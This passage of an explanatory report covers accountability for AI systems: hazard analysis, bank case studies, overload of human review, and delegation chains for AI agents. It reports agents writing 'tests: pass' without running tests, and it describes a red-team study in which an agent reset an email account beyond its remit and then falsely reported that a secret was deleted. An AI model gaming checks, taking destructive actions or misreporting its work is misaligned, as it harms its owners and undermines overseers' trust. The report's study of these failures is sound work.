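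Feedback can fail for ordinary reasons. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) combines fieldwork on a fall-prevention tool in England with a review of 22 long-term studies and workshops with practitioners. In one reviewed study, a tool generated medical histories that clinicians rarely received because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them. A diagram based on the software's specification would have shown a working link between the tool and the clinicians. A mapper can check for this by asking the people at both ends of a link when something last passed between them.

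### Rights to stop and to change

The right to stop using a model is different from the right to change it. The hospital can stop using the ranking, but only the vendor can repair the model or restore last week's version. If the model is faulty, the hospital must either keep using it as it is or work without it until the vendor fixes it.

The hospital should therefore settle several points before it starts to rely on the model:

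- who may suspend it, including at night and at weekends;
- how quickly the vendor must act on a request to stop, and what the hospital can do if it does not;
- whether the hospital can demand the previous version;
- who may change the settings, and whom they must tell;
- who may restart the model, and on what evidence.

Reinmund and colleagues found that tools often fit clinical practice badly when the people with authority over their design are far from the point of care. For example, managers may choose early on to have a tool predict long-term costs, even though frontline staff need help with an immediate decision. A right to change the threshold would not help those staff, because the tool would still predict long-term costs.

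### What analysts have found in AI systems

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to the sepsis alert, to an insulin system that adjusts patients' doses without human approval, and to the use of image generators for storyboards. They drew on a meeting with a developer and a published paper for the sepsis alert, and on eight interviews and a 15-person workshop for the image generators. The lead author carried out the analyses, and the co-authors reviewed them.

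In the sepsis case, Rismani and colleagues identified a hazard that an audit of the model alone could miss. Even if the model met its targets for accuracy and fairness, a doctor who misunderstood the reason for an alert could still order the wrong test. The analyst can trace the resulting harm to missing training data, a weakness in the model, the doctor's misunderstanding, or a combination of these. The researchers did not audit the model, so the example shows only that an audit could miss the hazard.

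Missing feedback was a common problem. Teams that built image generators often used datasets that other people had collected earlier, and had no way to report problems to those people. Rismani and colleagues also found that retraining, updates or wider use can change what a model does faster than its safeguards change. Analysts of conventional systems do not usually consider this kind of cause.

*RL-STPA* (2026) considers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error how to act. STPA's steps correspond clearly to the engineered components of a conventional system, but analysts have to reinterpret those steps for a neural network's learned control policy. Unlike a thermostat's rule, which an engineer can look up, the insulin system's rule is spread across learned numbers and may change as the system adapts.

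A broader study, *System Safety for Health Information Technology* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues at MIT, 2025), used STPA to examine software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, including tools that support clinical decisions. It identified seven recurring weaknesses, including delayed or unused feedback, inadequate oversight and clinical rules with no clear owner. The study is not specifically about machine learning, but a rule without an owner is a serious problem in any system because staff who find an error may not know who can correct it.

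The evidence that STPA outperforms other methods comes largely from its developers. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and catching these earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This was a hindsight judgment about the reliability of online services, not a test on an AI model. For *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), one researcher applied STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, to the development and use of image generators. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours for one part of the process, so a hospital could make time to try it.

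### Two Dutch banks

Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, used ideas from the same field of system safety to look for weaknesses around machine-learning models at two Dutch banks. From the literature, they collected 24 vulnerabilities and grouped them under eight headings:

- misspecification of the wider system;
- bias and error;
- interpretation of the output;
- *performative behaviour*, where predictions change what people do;
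- adaptation, where users depart from the intended use;
- change over time;
- effects on later processes;
- accountability.

In late 2021 and early 2022, they interviewed 18 people to check these headings against practice. Eleven worked for the banks or an outside engineering firm, and seven for regulators or civil-society organisations. Bank A used models to help analysts find suspicious transactions. Bank B used a model to choose which customers to email about investing.

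At Bank A, a second data scientist checked every piece of code, an independent team validated each model, and staff monitored performance every month. But according to one analyst, nobody had tested a newer model inside the case-management software that the analysts used. When the model went live, it produced alerts with no transactions attached and cited features that the analysts could not see in the customer's account.

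The interviews also revealed who could change each system:

| Change | Who could make it | Check or limit |
|---|---|---|
| New version of Bank A's model | Data science team | Strict governance checks |
| Data that feeds Bank A's model | IT department | No equivalent checks |
| Threshold for Bank B's emails | Marketing analyst | Instruction not to change it often |
| Bank B's model | Outside engineering firm | The bank had to ask the firm |

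At Bank A, the IT department controlled the data, so it could change the model's output without changing the model. This gave the department power over the system, although the governance process treated the data scientists as the people who changed it. At Bank B, nobody had officially defined who was responsible for the model and its output.

Dobbe and Wolters also criticise the software that many companies use to test and release new model versions automatically. A version can pass every technical check and still change how its users have to work. Established safety practice requires a separate review of such changes before release.

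Two banks are a small sample, and the interviews took place before generative AI became common. Performative behaviour hardly came up at either bank, which could mean that it mattered little or that nobody had thought about it. Dobbe and Wolters propose ten guidelines, including early involvement of users and feedback channels for different stakeholders, but have not tested them. They also did not study the conditions for effective oversight. Their map helps to find weaknesses, but a manager still needs a control structure to tell whether a stop order would arrive in time.

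### Tracking and tracing

A system that people can switch off quickly may still not do what they have reason to want. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven addressed this problem with two conditions for *meaningful human control*, the standard that Walton criticises for leaving open who chooses the criteria. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control their actions if those actions come from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

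The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose many of the X-rays used to train the hospital's model came from patients who already had a chest drain, a tube that treats a collapsed lung. The model might learn to recognise the tube and score well on similar test images, yet move treated patients ahead of untreated ones, who need help sooner. The hospital wants the most urgent cases first, and the model would not be tracking that reason.

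The second condition, *tracing*, requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If the vendor's engineer understands the model but thinks the hospital is responsible for patients, and the medical director accepts responsibility but does not understand the model, neither meets the condition.

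Neither condition requires a person to be ready to stop the system. A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians may track its driver's reasons better than a tired driver would. Conversely, a hospital able to stop its model within seconds could still fail the tracking condition, because the model had learned to recognise the tube.

In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio tried to turn these conditions into something designers can check. They arranged reasons by how closely they relate to a system's behaviour. A driver's intention to turn left is close to what the car does, while a government's aim of safer roads is more distant. A designer can then specify whose reasons a system should respond to, and which take priority when they conflict.

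Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues went further in *Meaningful Human Control* (2023), which proposes four properties and illustrates them with automated vehicles and hiring software. The hospital could test for them like this:

| Property | Possible test |
|---|---|
| People have set moral and practical limits on where the system may operate, and it stays within them | If the model is only for adults, send it a child's X-ray and check that it declines to rank it |
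| People and the system represent the task in compatible ways | Ask radiologists what first place in the queue means, and compare their answers with what the vendor trained the model to detect |
| People have enough ability and authority for the responsibility they carry | Hold a suspension drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time it |
| The system's actions are linked to people who know they are responsible | Pick ten rankings and ask who approved the model version and settings behind each |

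To test tracking, the hospital could measure accuracy separately on X-rays without chest drains. The tests still need a pass mark, which someone has to set for each system. A suspension that takes 20 minutes may be fast enough for a queue of X-rays but far too slow for an insulin pump.

### When nobody is at the top

Many AI deployments lack the top-to-bottom hierarchy of a control structure. The hospital pays the vendor but cannot command it, and some important suppliers may not be visible at all. If the hospital had downloaded a freely available model and run it on its own computers, the developer might have no way to switch it off. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that a diagram of orders and feedback captures shared decisions and social influence poorly. For example, two radiologists may persuade each other over lunch to trust the model.

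One reply is that an analyst can draw several diagrams for different circumstances, as in the optional and compulsory versions of the sepsis alert. Another is that a missing controller is a useful finding. In a 2023 report for the US Food and Drug Administration, Leveson, Thomas and colleagues at MIT interviewed 50 people about how laboratories exchange diagnostic data. They found that oversight was split between agencies, with gaps that no agency clearly covered, and recommended that someone take responsibility for those gaps.

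This reply is convincing when some organisation could fill the gap, as a federal agency could in the laboratory case. It is weaker for a downloaded model, because no new controller could recall every copy. The diagram can also overstate a weak relationship. A mapper should draw orders and requests differently, so that nobody mistakes the hospital's call to the help desk for an order.

### Who ought to act

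A control structure shows who can act, but not who should. Suppose the vendor serves 80 hospitals and has the widest control because it can switch the model off for all of them at once. 60 of those hospitals may not use the affected scanners, and some may depend on the ranking to cope overnight. Whether the vendor should stop the model everywhere depends on how the risks compare and who has a right to decide for those patients.

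Defenders of STPA can reply that stakeholders bring in their values at the first step, when they choose the losses. Rismani and colleagues add that a written list lets others see and challenge omissions. But the list doesn't assign anyone the duty to prevent those losses. Leveson and Thomas also allow management, regulators or customers to define the losses, so the hospital could complete the analysis without consulting any patients.

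It is better to use the control structure alongside a responsibility model. If someone has a duty to stop the system, the mapper can check whether the control structure gives them a way to do so in time. The medical director fails this check because her order takes 15 hours to reach the model. The hospital could transfer both the duty and the local switch to the head of radiology, but she would then have to be on call every night or share the duty with colleagues. The control structure does not show whether that would be fair to her.

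## Can the person who approves a decision understand it?

The recruiter at the logistics firm can block any rejection on his list, but 36 seconds is too short to judge whether a score is fair. This problem is growing faster at software companies, where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) can write code changes faster than people can read them. A company may still require an engineer to approve every change, and its records will show that an engineer did, whether or not the engineer understood it.

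*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) uses its title to describe a decision that took effect although nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. It argues that such decisions become unavoidable once an organisation combines enough automation with approval by individuals.

### Authority and capacity

*Authority* here has its usual sense of a recognised right to make a decision, which a person or team can hold without understanding the decision. *Capacity*, or verification capacity, means being able to reconstruct, in the time available, what went into the decision, how the system reached the result and how it might fail. This takes time, attention and access to the original material, such as the code. An expert lacks capacity with only two minutes to spare, or with a free afternoon but no access to the code.

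A decision D falls into a responsibility vacuum if it took effect and no entity E had both:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

Suppose the provider of the payroll screening tool uses coding agents, and an agent's change raises the deduction for employment gaps from nine points to twelve. The reviewer who approved the change had the authority to do so but no time to work out what it did. A data scientist at the company would have seen at once how it would affect carers, but she has no say in releases. The company employs people with the authority to approve the change and people with the capacity to understand it, but no one had both.

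The definition depends on what people were able to do, so it does not cover carelessness. A reviewer who had an hour to read the change but spent it on his phone had both authority and capacity, and neglected his job. A responsibility gap requires harm, but this definition does not, so a harmless change that nobody could have understood before its release also counts.

Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, had already used the phrase for a different problem. They interviewed 21 people who work on healthcare AI and found that often nobody was responsible for monitoring and maintenance. One interviewee recalled a laboratory computer system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed. The guidewords of a responsibility model should reveal this kind of unassigned task. In Romanchuk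 and Bondar's version, someone has the task and follows the procedure correctly but cannot achieve its purpose.

They illustrate how an inquiry into such a decision might go. The reviewer relied on automated checks, one of which looked for the words "tests: pass" in the agent's report, which an agent can write without running any tests. The software that coordinates the agents had confirmed only that the agent declared itself finished and had no open tasks. Every part worked as designed, but the inquiry never reaches anyone who both authorised the change and could have understood it. The approval record looks the same whether the reviewer read the code or only glanced at the test results.

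### More decisions than anyone can check

Romanchuk and Bondar compare two rates. G is the number of decisions that need approval in a given period, and H is the number that people can meaningfully verify in the same period. While G is no greater than H, reviewers can understand what they approve. They argue that a vacuum must eventually appear as G grows, under five conditions:

- agents can produce more decisions than any fixed group of reviewers can verify;
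- every decision needs a formal approval from a person;
- nobody owns decisions in batches;
- the organisation favours speed over careful checking;
- authority attaches to individual decisions, and not to the batch or the system.

Suppose the provider has three reviewers who each spend six hours a day on reviews, and a change takes ten minutes to understand. They have 3 × 6 × 60 = 1,080 minutes between them, so H is 108 changes a day. If the agents produce 400 changes a day, each gets 2.7 minutes on average.

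Reviewers can read 108 of the 400 changes properly and approve the other 292 without reading them. If they instead divide their time evenly among all 400, they understand none of the changes they approve. Romanchuk and Bondar describe a sharp threshold, G > τH, beyond which verification stops working as a basis for decisions. If five minutes were just enough to understand a change, τ would be 2 and the threshold would be 216 changes a day.

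The provider could respond in several ways:

| Response | Changes a day | Minutes per reviewed change | Released without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, time spread evenly | 400 | 2.7 | 400 |
| Automated checks reject 100 faulty changes first | 300 | 3.6 | 300 |
| Hire nine more reviewers | 400 | 10.8 | 0 |
| Cap output at 108 | 108 | 10 | 0 |
| Review a random sample of 108 | 400 | 10 | 292 |

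Romanchuk and Bondar think more automated checks would make matters worse. Every check produces another result to look at, and a green tick is quicker to read than code. If reading the results takes 30 seconds, only 2.2 minutes remain for the change itself. Reviewers who rarely open the code also become less familiar with it, which lowers H further. The checks cover only what somebody thought to specify. The twelve-point deduction would pass every test, because no test specifies how many points an applicant should lose for spending two years caring for a parent.

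Their view of checks seems too bleak for changes that software can verify. If an agent renames a variable in 200 files, software can establish that the program still does the same thing, so nobody needs to spend ten minutes reviewing it. The provider would benefit from taking such changes out of the queue, as long as a person who understands the check decides which changes qualify.

Hiring more reviewers only postpones overload if output keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) models review load as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs, and compares it with the reviewers' total time. If load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff postpones overload by 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). The provider's twelve reviewers could handle 432 changes a day, and at that rate of growth they would fall behind in less than four months.

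Naito's model is uncalibrated and concerns institutions that anyone can submit work to, such as patent offices. A patent office cannot stop people from applying, whereas the provider decides how many agents to run. If the provider's reviewers are overloaded, that results from a management decision, and the manager who made it should appear on the map.

A cap on the number of changes is also easy to get around. If the agents bundle changes in groups of four, the count falls to 100 a day, but each bundle may take 40 minutes to understand, or 4,000 minutes in all. Naito would therefore cap the estimated review load, calculated from things software can count, such as a document's length.

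Sampling leaves most changes unread. If eight of the 400 changes (2%) contain a serious fault, a random sample of 108 will include about two of them. The provider could instead read all 60 changes that affect scoring, which takes 600 minutes, and use the remaining 480 minutes to sample 48 of the other 340.

### What the argument assumes

Romanchuk and Bondar say their argument does not require anyone to measure the threshold τ, because for any fixed H, a large enough G exceeds it. That is true, but a manager cannot use it to judge whether 150 changes a day is too many. They offer no data and describe their case study as schematic.

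They also assert that verification collapses at a threshold, but it might instead get worse gradually as time runs short. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. This is good evidence that less time makes review worse, but it does not show a point at which review stops working.

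The argument depends heavily on the five conditions. If the provider caps its output, the first no longer holds, and if it appoints owners for batches, the third and fifth no longer hold. Romanchuk and Bondar accept this, since their remedies remove conditions. So the vacuum results from one way of organising approval, though it is the common one.

Dividing minutes by decisions also hides cases in which time is not the main obstacle. An approver may have plenty of time but a file that has lost its caveats through qualification attrition. Similarly, nobody has given the recruiter the scoring rules, so his H is zero whether he has 36 seconds or a week.

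### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company through a large rise in output. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the product. The company gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

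| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The first row shows a rise to 2.09 times the baseline among the 564 developers with at least three active months. AI probably accounts for only part of this rise. Developers chose when to start using the tools, and when He et al. compared each developer with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was a smaller rise, to 1.46 times.

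The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment. For every 100 pull requests before the rise, there were 310 by the end. The number with human comments rose from roughly 39 to about 65, while the number without any quadrupled, from 61 to 245.

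The available measures of quality hardly changed. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it fell by six points, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. If hurried reviewers had let more bugs through, AI-written changes should have needed more fixes afterward. Developers did open more fixes in the following week, but they also opened more new features, and the two increases differed by 0.3 percentage points, well within chance.

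None of these measures shows whether reviewers understood the changes. A reviewer may read every line, find nothing wrong and approve the change without comment, or may comment on a variable's name without understanding what the change is for. Reversals are also a crude test, because they miss security holes, slow damage to the code and faults that nobody has noticed yet. The twelve-point deduction would probably never lead to a reversal, since the program would run perfectly. The study is strong evidence that human scrutiny per change fell, but fairly weak evidence that this did no harm.

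The company also departed from Romanchuk and Bondar's prediction that people will keep approving everything but stop understanding it. Silent approvals made up about half of pull requests throughout, but the share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, and near the end the company introduced automatic approval. For changes without human review, it had dropped the second of the five conditions. The developer who directed the AI may have understood the change, in which case there was no vacuum, but that is less likely if the AI wrote most of it. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in 2026, developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without.

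Studies of open-source projects show a similar pattern, with exceptions. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined AI projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review, and that those from developers who did not own the code got the least scrutiny. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones. He et al. also found 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Reviewers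 seem to give each line less attention because they have more code to read, not because AI wrote it.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Governments relied on human oversight well before coding agents existed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviewed policies that let public bodies use algorithms as long as a person oversees the decision. He warned that if people cannot oversee algorithms as intended, such policies make matters worse, because they ease public concern without fixing the algorithms. Later laws, including the EU's AI Act, still depend on human oversight.

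Experiments give his warning some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. A reviewer with a long queue can approve a decision with one click but must write an explanation to object, so the easier choice lets errors through.

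*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence, of which the model got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Seeing the answers therefore helped, but mainly on the questions where an overseer was least needed. A wider synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited in *Executive Judgement*, found that people and AI together did no better on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

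*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Participants from the US Military Academy at West Point and from the general public made an identification, saw advice that sometimes contradicted it, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted a switch to a wrong recommendation as automation bias, and its rate was 9% or lower in both groups. The rate may have been low partly because participants had to answer before they saw the advice. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which this order reduced over-reliance, although people preferred designs that did not require it. However, the West Point study measured only how often people followed bad advice. Reviewers probably fail more often by missing a problem that the software has also missed.

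These participants had a single question to consider and, as far as anyone knows, no queue of 400 waiting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and that this can go on for a long time before a failure exposes it. An organisation can test for this by planting known errors. If the provider added five faulty changes to each day's queue and its reviewers caught one, it would learn more about how well they review than it could from 400 signatures.

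Telling people they will have to answer for their decisions can help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked more and relied less on automation. But this works only if checking is possible. Making a reviewer with 2.7 minutes feel more accountable doesn't give them more time to check, and mostly makes them easier to blame.

### Who answers under each remedy

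Romanchuk and Bondar offer three remedies: slow the output to a rate people can verify, make someone responsible for batches or for the whole system, or let the system decide and treat the results as the organisation's liability. They say little about who would then answer to whom, but each remedy implies some arrangement for that.

| Remedy | Who answers, and to whom | What they can explain | Main cost |
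|---|---|---|---|
| Slower output | The reviewer, to a manager, for each decision | Why this decision was sound | Most of the speed that automation offers |
| Batch ownership | A named owner, to senior management, for the batch | The error rate, the checks and the decision to continue | Some errors get through, and the owner accepts that in advance |
| System-level liability | The organisation, to a court, regulator or customer | What the system was for and what went wrong overall | Possibly nobody can explain a single decision |

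Capping the system's output keeps the familiar arrangement in which a person approves each decision, and it is the only remedy that ensures every decision has an informed approver. The executive who sets the cap must also answer for it, since there will be commercial pressure to raise it.

The owner of a batch of changes must have a decision they can understand, such as whether the error rate is low enough to continue. If the provider makes its head of engineering the owner of 8,000 changes a month and she just signs a form on the last Friday, the responsibility vacuum grows. Suppose instead that she has reviewers read a random 400 of the changes properly, and they find six serious faults, a rate of 1.5%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 3%. If she has set a limit of 1%, she must decide beforehand whether an uncertain result stops the releases, and she needs the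 power to stop them.

The *comprehension audits* that Bodkin and colleagues propose for companies building advanced AI come close to a working test of whether people understand what they approve. They note that Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, under a definition in which people approve the output but need not understand it. In an audit, independent experts choose a *contribution*, a meaningful piece of work that may contain many pull requests. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it. At short notice and without AI help, the people responsible must explain its design, how it works and the choices behind it. For each important aspect, at least one of them must be able to answer questions. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can show that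 they understand it.

Auditors would check only a random sample of contributions. If contributors could not explain a quarter of their work, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such failure. If they could not explain 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. Sampling can therefore detect a general loss of understanding, but not find every piece of work that nobody understands. No company has yet tried the scheme, and an auditor who depends on the company for fees or access may hesitate to fail anyone.

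System-level liability most accurately describes what a company does when it lets software approve changes. Romanchuk and Bondar concede that it moves responsibility to the organisation but leaves the vacuum in place for individual decisions. That may be acceptable when the loss is money and the organisation can pay. It is less suitable for the payroll applicant, who wanted to know why she scored 54.

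Combining the remedies seems better than choosing one. The provider could have a person read every change to the scoring rules, assign all other changes to a batch owner, and accept liability for whatever both of them miss. A reviewer would then have ten minutes to read a change to the gap deduction and the right to refuse it.

Batch ownership has another weakness when decisions concern people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve each decision from those who step in on exceptions and those who review overall performance. Reviewing overall performance is practical for large volumes of decisions, but the reviewer learns of harm to an individual late. It would not help the applicant if the logistics firm's batch owner told her that 98% of scores passed the last audit.

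The firm could keep individual review for applicants who ask for it. If 20 of the 400 rejected applicants challenged the result and each challenge took ten minutes, the recruiter would spend 200 of his 240 minutes on them and have 40 left to check a sample of the others. He would then have time to understand each challenger's case, but he would still need the scoring rules from the provider.

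## When software agents act, whose action is it?

Every rejection at the logistics firm at least carries the name of the recruiter who approved it. That might change if the firm used AI agents to recruit for its next vacancy. Suppose the personnel manager tells an agent to "sort out the interviews for the payroll job". The agent picks the candidates and hands the scheduling to a second agent, which uses a third to book rooms. A woman the firm has already rejected then receives an invitation by email. To explain this to her, someone has to find out which agent sent it, on whose authority and with what instructions.

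The answer also depends on whether the agent is a proxy or an off-the-shelf tool. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a proxy as representing its user, so it should take the risks the user would take. An off-the-shelf tool takes risks within limits set by its developer. If the manager told the agent to invite extra people in case some dropped out, the stray invitation follows from her own choice. If the developer built in that habit, she may not know about it. A map should therefore record who set the agent's attitude to risk as well as who switched it on.

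### How the trail gets lost

An agent usually receives authority through a *credential*, which is data it presents to a service, such as the firm's email system, to prove what it may do. Calendar apps already work this way. Once a user agrees that an app may read her calendar, the calendar service gives it access. But the usual login standards were built around people, and *AI Identity* (2026) explains that agents do not fit them because an agent may act long after anyone last gave it an instruction and may use several services for one task.

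The sequence of grants from the manager to the first agent, and from that agent to the others, is a *delegation chain*. Sharing a login is the simplest way to break it. If the manager gives the agent her password, the email system will list her as the sender of every email the agent sends.

The service may also treat an agent as more capable than it is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a physician's agent that logs in to a medical portal with credentials that do not mention its limits. The portal gives the agent access to all the patient's records, including a video it cannot process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the physician overlooks the standard warning that some information went unused.

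A vague instruction such as "Sort out the interviews" leaves open whether the agent may write to people the firm has rejected, so if it does, nobody can tell afterwards whether the agent exceeded its authority. A stricter prompt helps only partly, because agents do not reliably follow their prompts and the services they use never receive those prompts.

An agent's memory can outlast its task. If the agent saves a note to offer an interview to anyone who complains, it may act on that note two months later, when that day's log contains no instruction from anyone. Agents also prompt one another, so the booking agent's log may contain the scheduling agent's request but none of the manager's words. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn that attribution gets harder with each step when one instruction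 sets off a long chain of actions.

### Three delegations

A well-kept chain for the payroll job might look like this:

| | Personnel manager | Recruitment agent | Scheduling agent | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject applicants | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read applications | All jobs | Payroll job only | No | No |
| Email applicants | Anyone | Payroll applicants | The 15 chosen for interview | No |
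| Book rooms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spending limit | £5,000 | £500 | £200 | £100 |
| Authority lasts | While in post | 14 days | 3 days | 1 day |

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, requires whoever delegates authority to agree to it explicitly and to pass on no more than they hold. Services must check the whole chain of delegation, and the proposal recommends time limits. If the booking agent requests a room for £150, the room-hire company can refuse, even though the scheduling agent could have paid for it.

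The chain also helps the firm trace the stray invitation. The booking agent cannot have sent it, because it has no permission to email anyone. If the scheduling agent sent it, either the recruitment agent had put the woman among the 15, or the email system failed to enforce the limit. The firm can check the list to find out which. If her name is on it, the firm knows that the recruitment agent chose her on the manager's authority, but cannot tell from the permissions why it did.

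Even if each agent passes on less authority than it holds, the total can exceed the original limit. The scheduling agent, which has a £200 limit, could set up three booking agents with £100 each, and together they could spend £300. Each delegation would pass a check on its own, so someone also has to add up the spending. The rule that nobody may pass on more than they hold also allows every agent to pass on everything it has.

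Cancelling a chain can be harder than creating it. If the manager withdraws her permission at 10 a.m. but the room-hire company checks only the expiry time, the booking agent can keep spending until the next morning. This is why the proposal calls revocation essential.

This table shows how a chain should work. *AI Identity* reports that, as of April 2026, no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of several agents verify who the original person was.

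### What each proposal records

Like a number plate, an *agent identifier* distinguishes one running copy of an agent from another, but it does not by itself show who sent the agent or what the agent was allowed to do.

South and colleagues attach that information to the identifier. The user issues a signed credential that describes the agent, its permissions and the user. A service can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent represents a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. They also propose turning ordinary-language instructions into access rules that an auditor can inspect. The manager's "sort out the interviews" would have to become something like the table above, and she would then notice that she had not decided what to do about rejected applicants.

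*AI Identity* describes two existing tools that could fill smaller gaps. One lets a person approve a request on a different device from the one that made it, so the manager could confirm a £600 booking on her phone. The other keeps passwords in a vault and gives the agent only a reference to them, so the agent never holds the passwords.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls for more extensive records. Before release, the parties would document which models, tools and add-on skills the system contains, how these depend on one another, and who maintains each one. Monitoring software would then record each step the agent takes. The record would also cover what each party knew or should have known, so that nobody could escape responsibility by keeping poor documentation.

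| Proposal | Who makes the record | Question it settles | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Whoever sets up the agent | Which agent acted? | Who sent it? |
| Authenticated delegation | The user | Who permitted the action? | Was it a sensible thing to do? |
| Delegation chain | Each person or agent that delegates | How did authority reach this agent? | Why did an agent use it as it did? |
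| Explicit provenance | Every party in the supply chain, with monitoring software | Which parties contributed, and what could they foresee? | Who has to explain it, and to whom? |

### From a record to a share of responsibility

Hu and colleagues define the causal contribution of party p to a harm ω, over a sequence of actions τ, as

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where τ₋ₚ is the sequence that would have followed without p's relevant decisions. Suppose the scheduling agent reveals all 15 candidates' email addresses to one another. The chance of this was 80% as things stood. It would have been 20% if the maker of the scheduling tool had hidden addresses by default, and 50% if the firm had tested the tool. The maker's contribution is 0.6 and the firm's is 0.3.

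A party bears responsibility in proportion to its contribution, but only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If the maker and the firm could both have foreseen it, the maker bears twice as much responsibility as the firm. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed this gap, for instance through standards or monitoring, but did not.

The formula does not determine how much remains. Shares of 60% for the maker, 30% for the firm and 10% for institutions satisfy all the conditions, and so do shares of 40%, 20% and 40%. The full version also scores each party separately on dimensions such as law and professional standards, and people have to choose the weights. Hu and colleagues think arguing over the weights is useful because it exposes disagreements about values.

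Their experiment tests a smaller claim, that software can detect trouble while an agent is still working. They trained monitors on records from four benchmarks, and every monitor predicted imminent failure better than chance. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one monitor gave agents a risk score of 0.51 after an unsuitable search query, 0.04 after a suitable one, and 0.43 after they left the site to search on Google.

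Hu and colleagues then attribute the bad query to the developer of the search skill, for not specifying its limits, and the detour to the platform operator, for not preventing it. But the monitor only predicts failure. It provides no evidence that either party caused it, so the researchers inferred the cause themselves. They call the example a concrete incident, although it comes from a benchmark in which nobody was harmed.

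Their conditions for release would also be hard to meet, because developers would have to test every combination of components that might run together. An agent with 20 skills has over a million combinations of two or more, so a developer would have to rule out nearly all of them in advance.

### Agents of Chaos

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six agents to find out how they behave around people with conflicting wishes, and invited 20 AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to make them fail. Each agent had a human owner, its own cloud machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents used the models Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 with OpenClaw, free software that gives a model memory and tools. They could run commands without restriction and rewrite their own operating instructions.

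In one case, a researcher gave a made-up password to Ash, an agent she did not own, and asked it to keep the password secret. She later asked it to delete the email containing the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It offered to reset the email account instead, and did so after she approved twice. The owner had to reinstall the mail software. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

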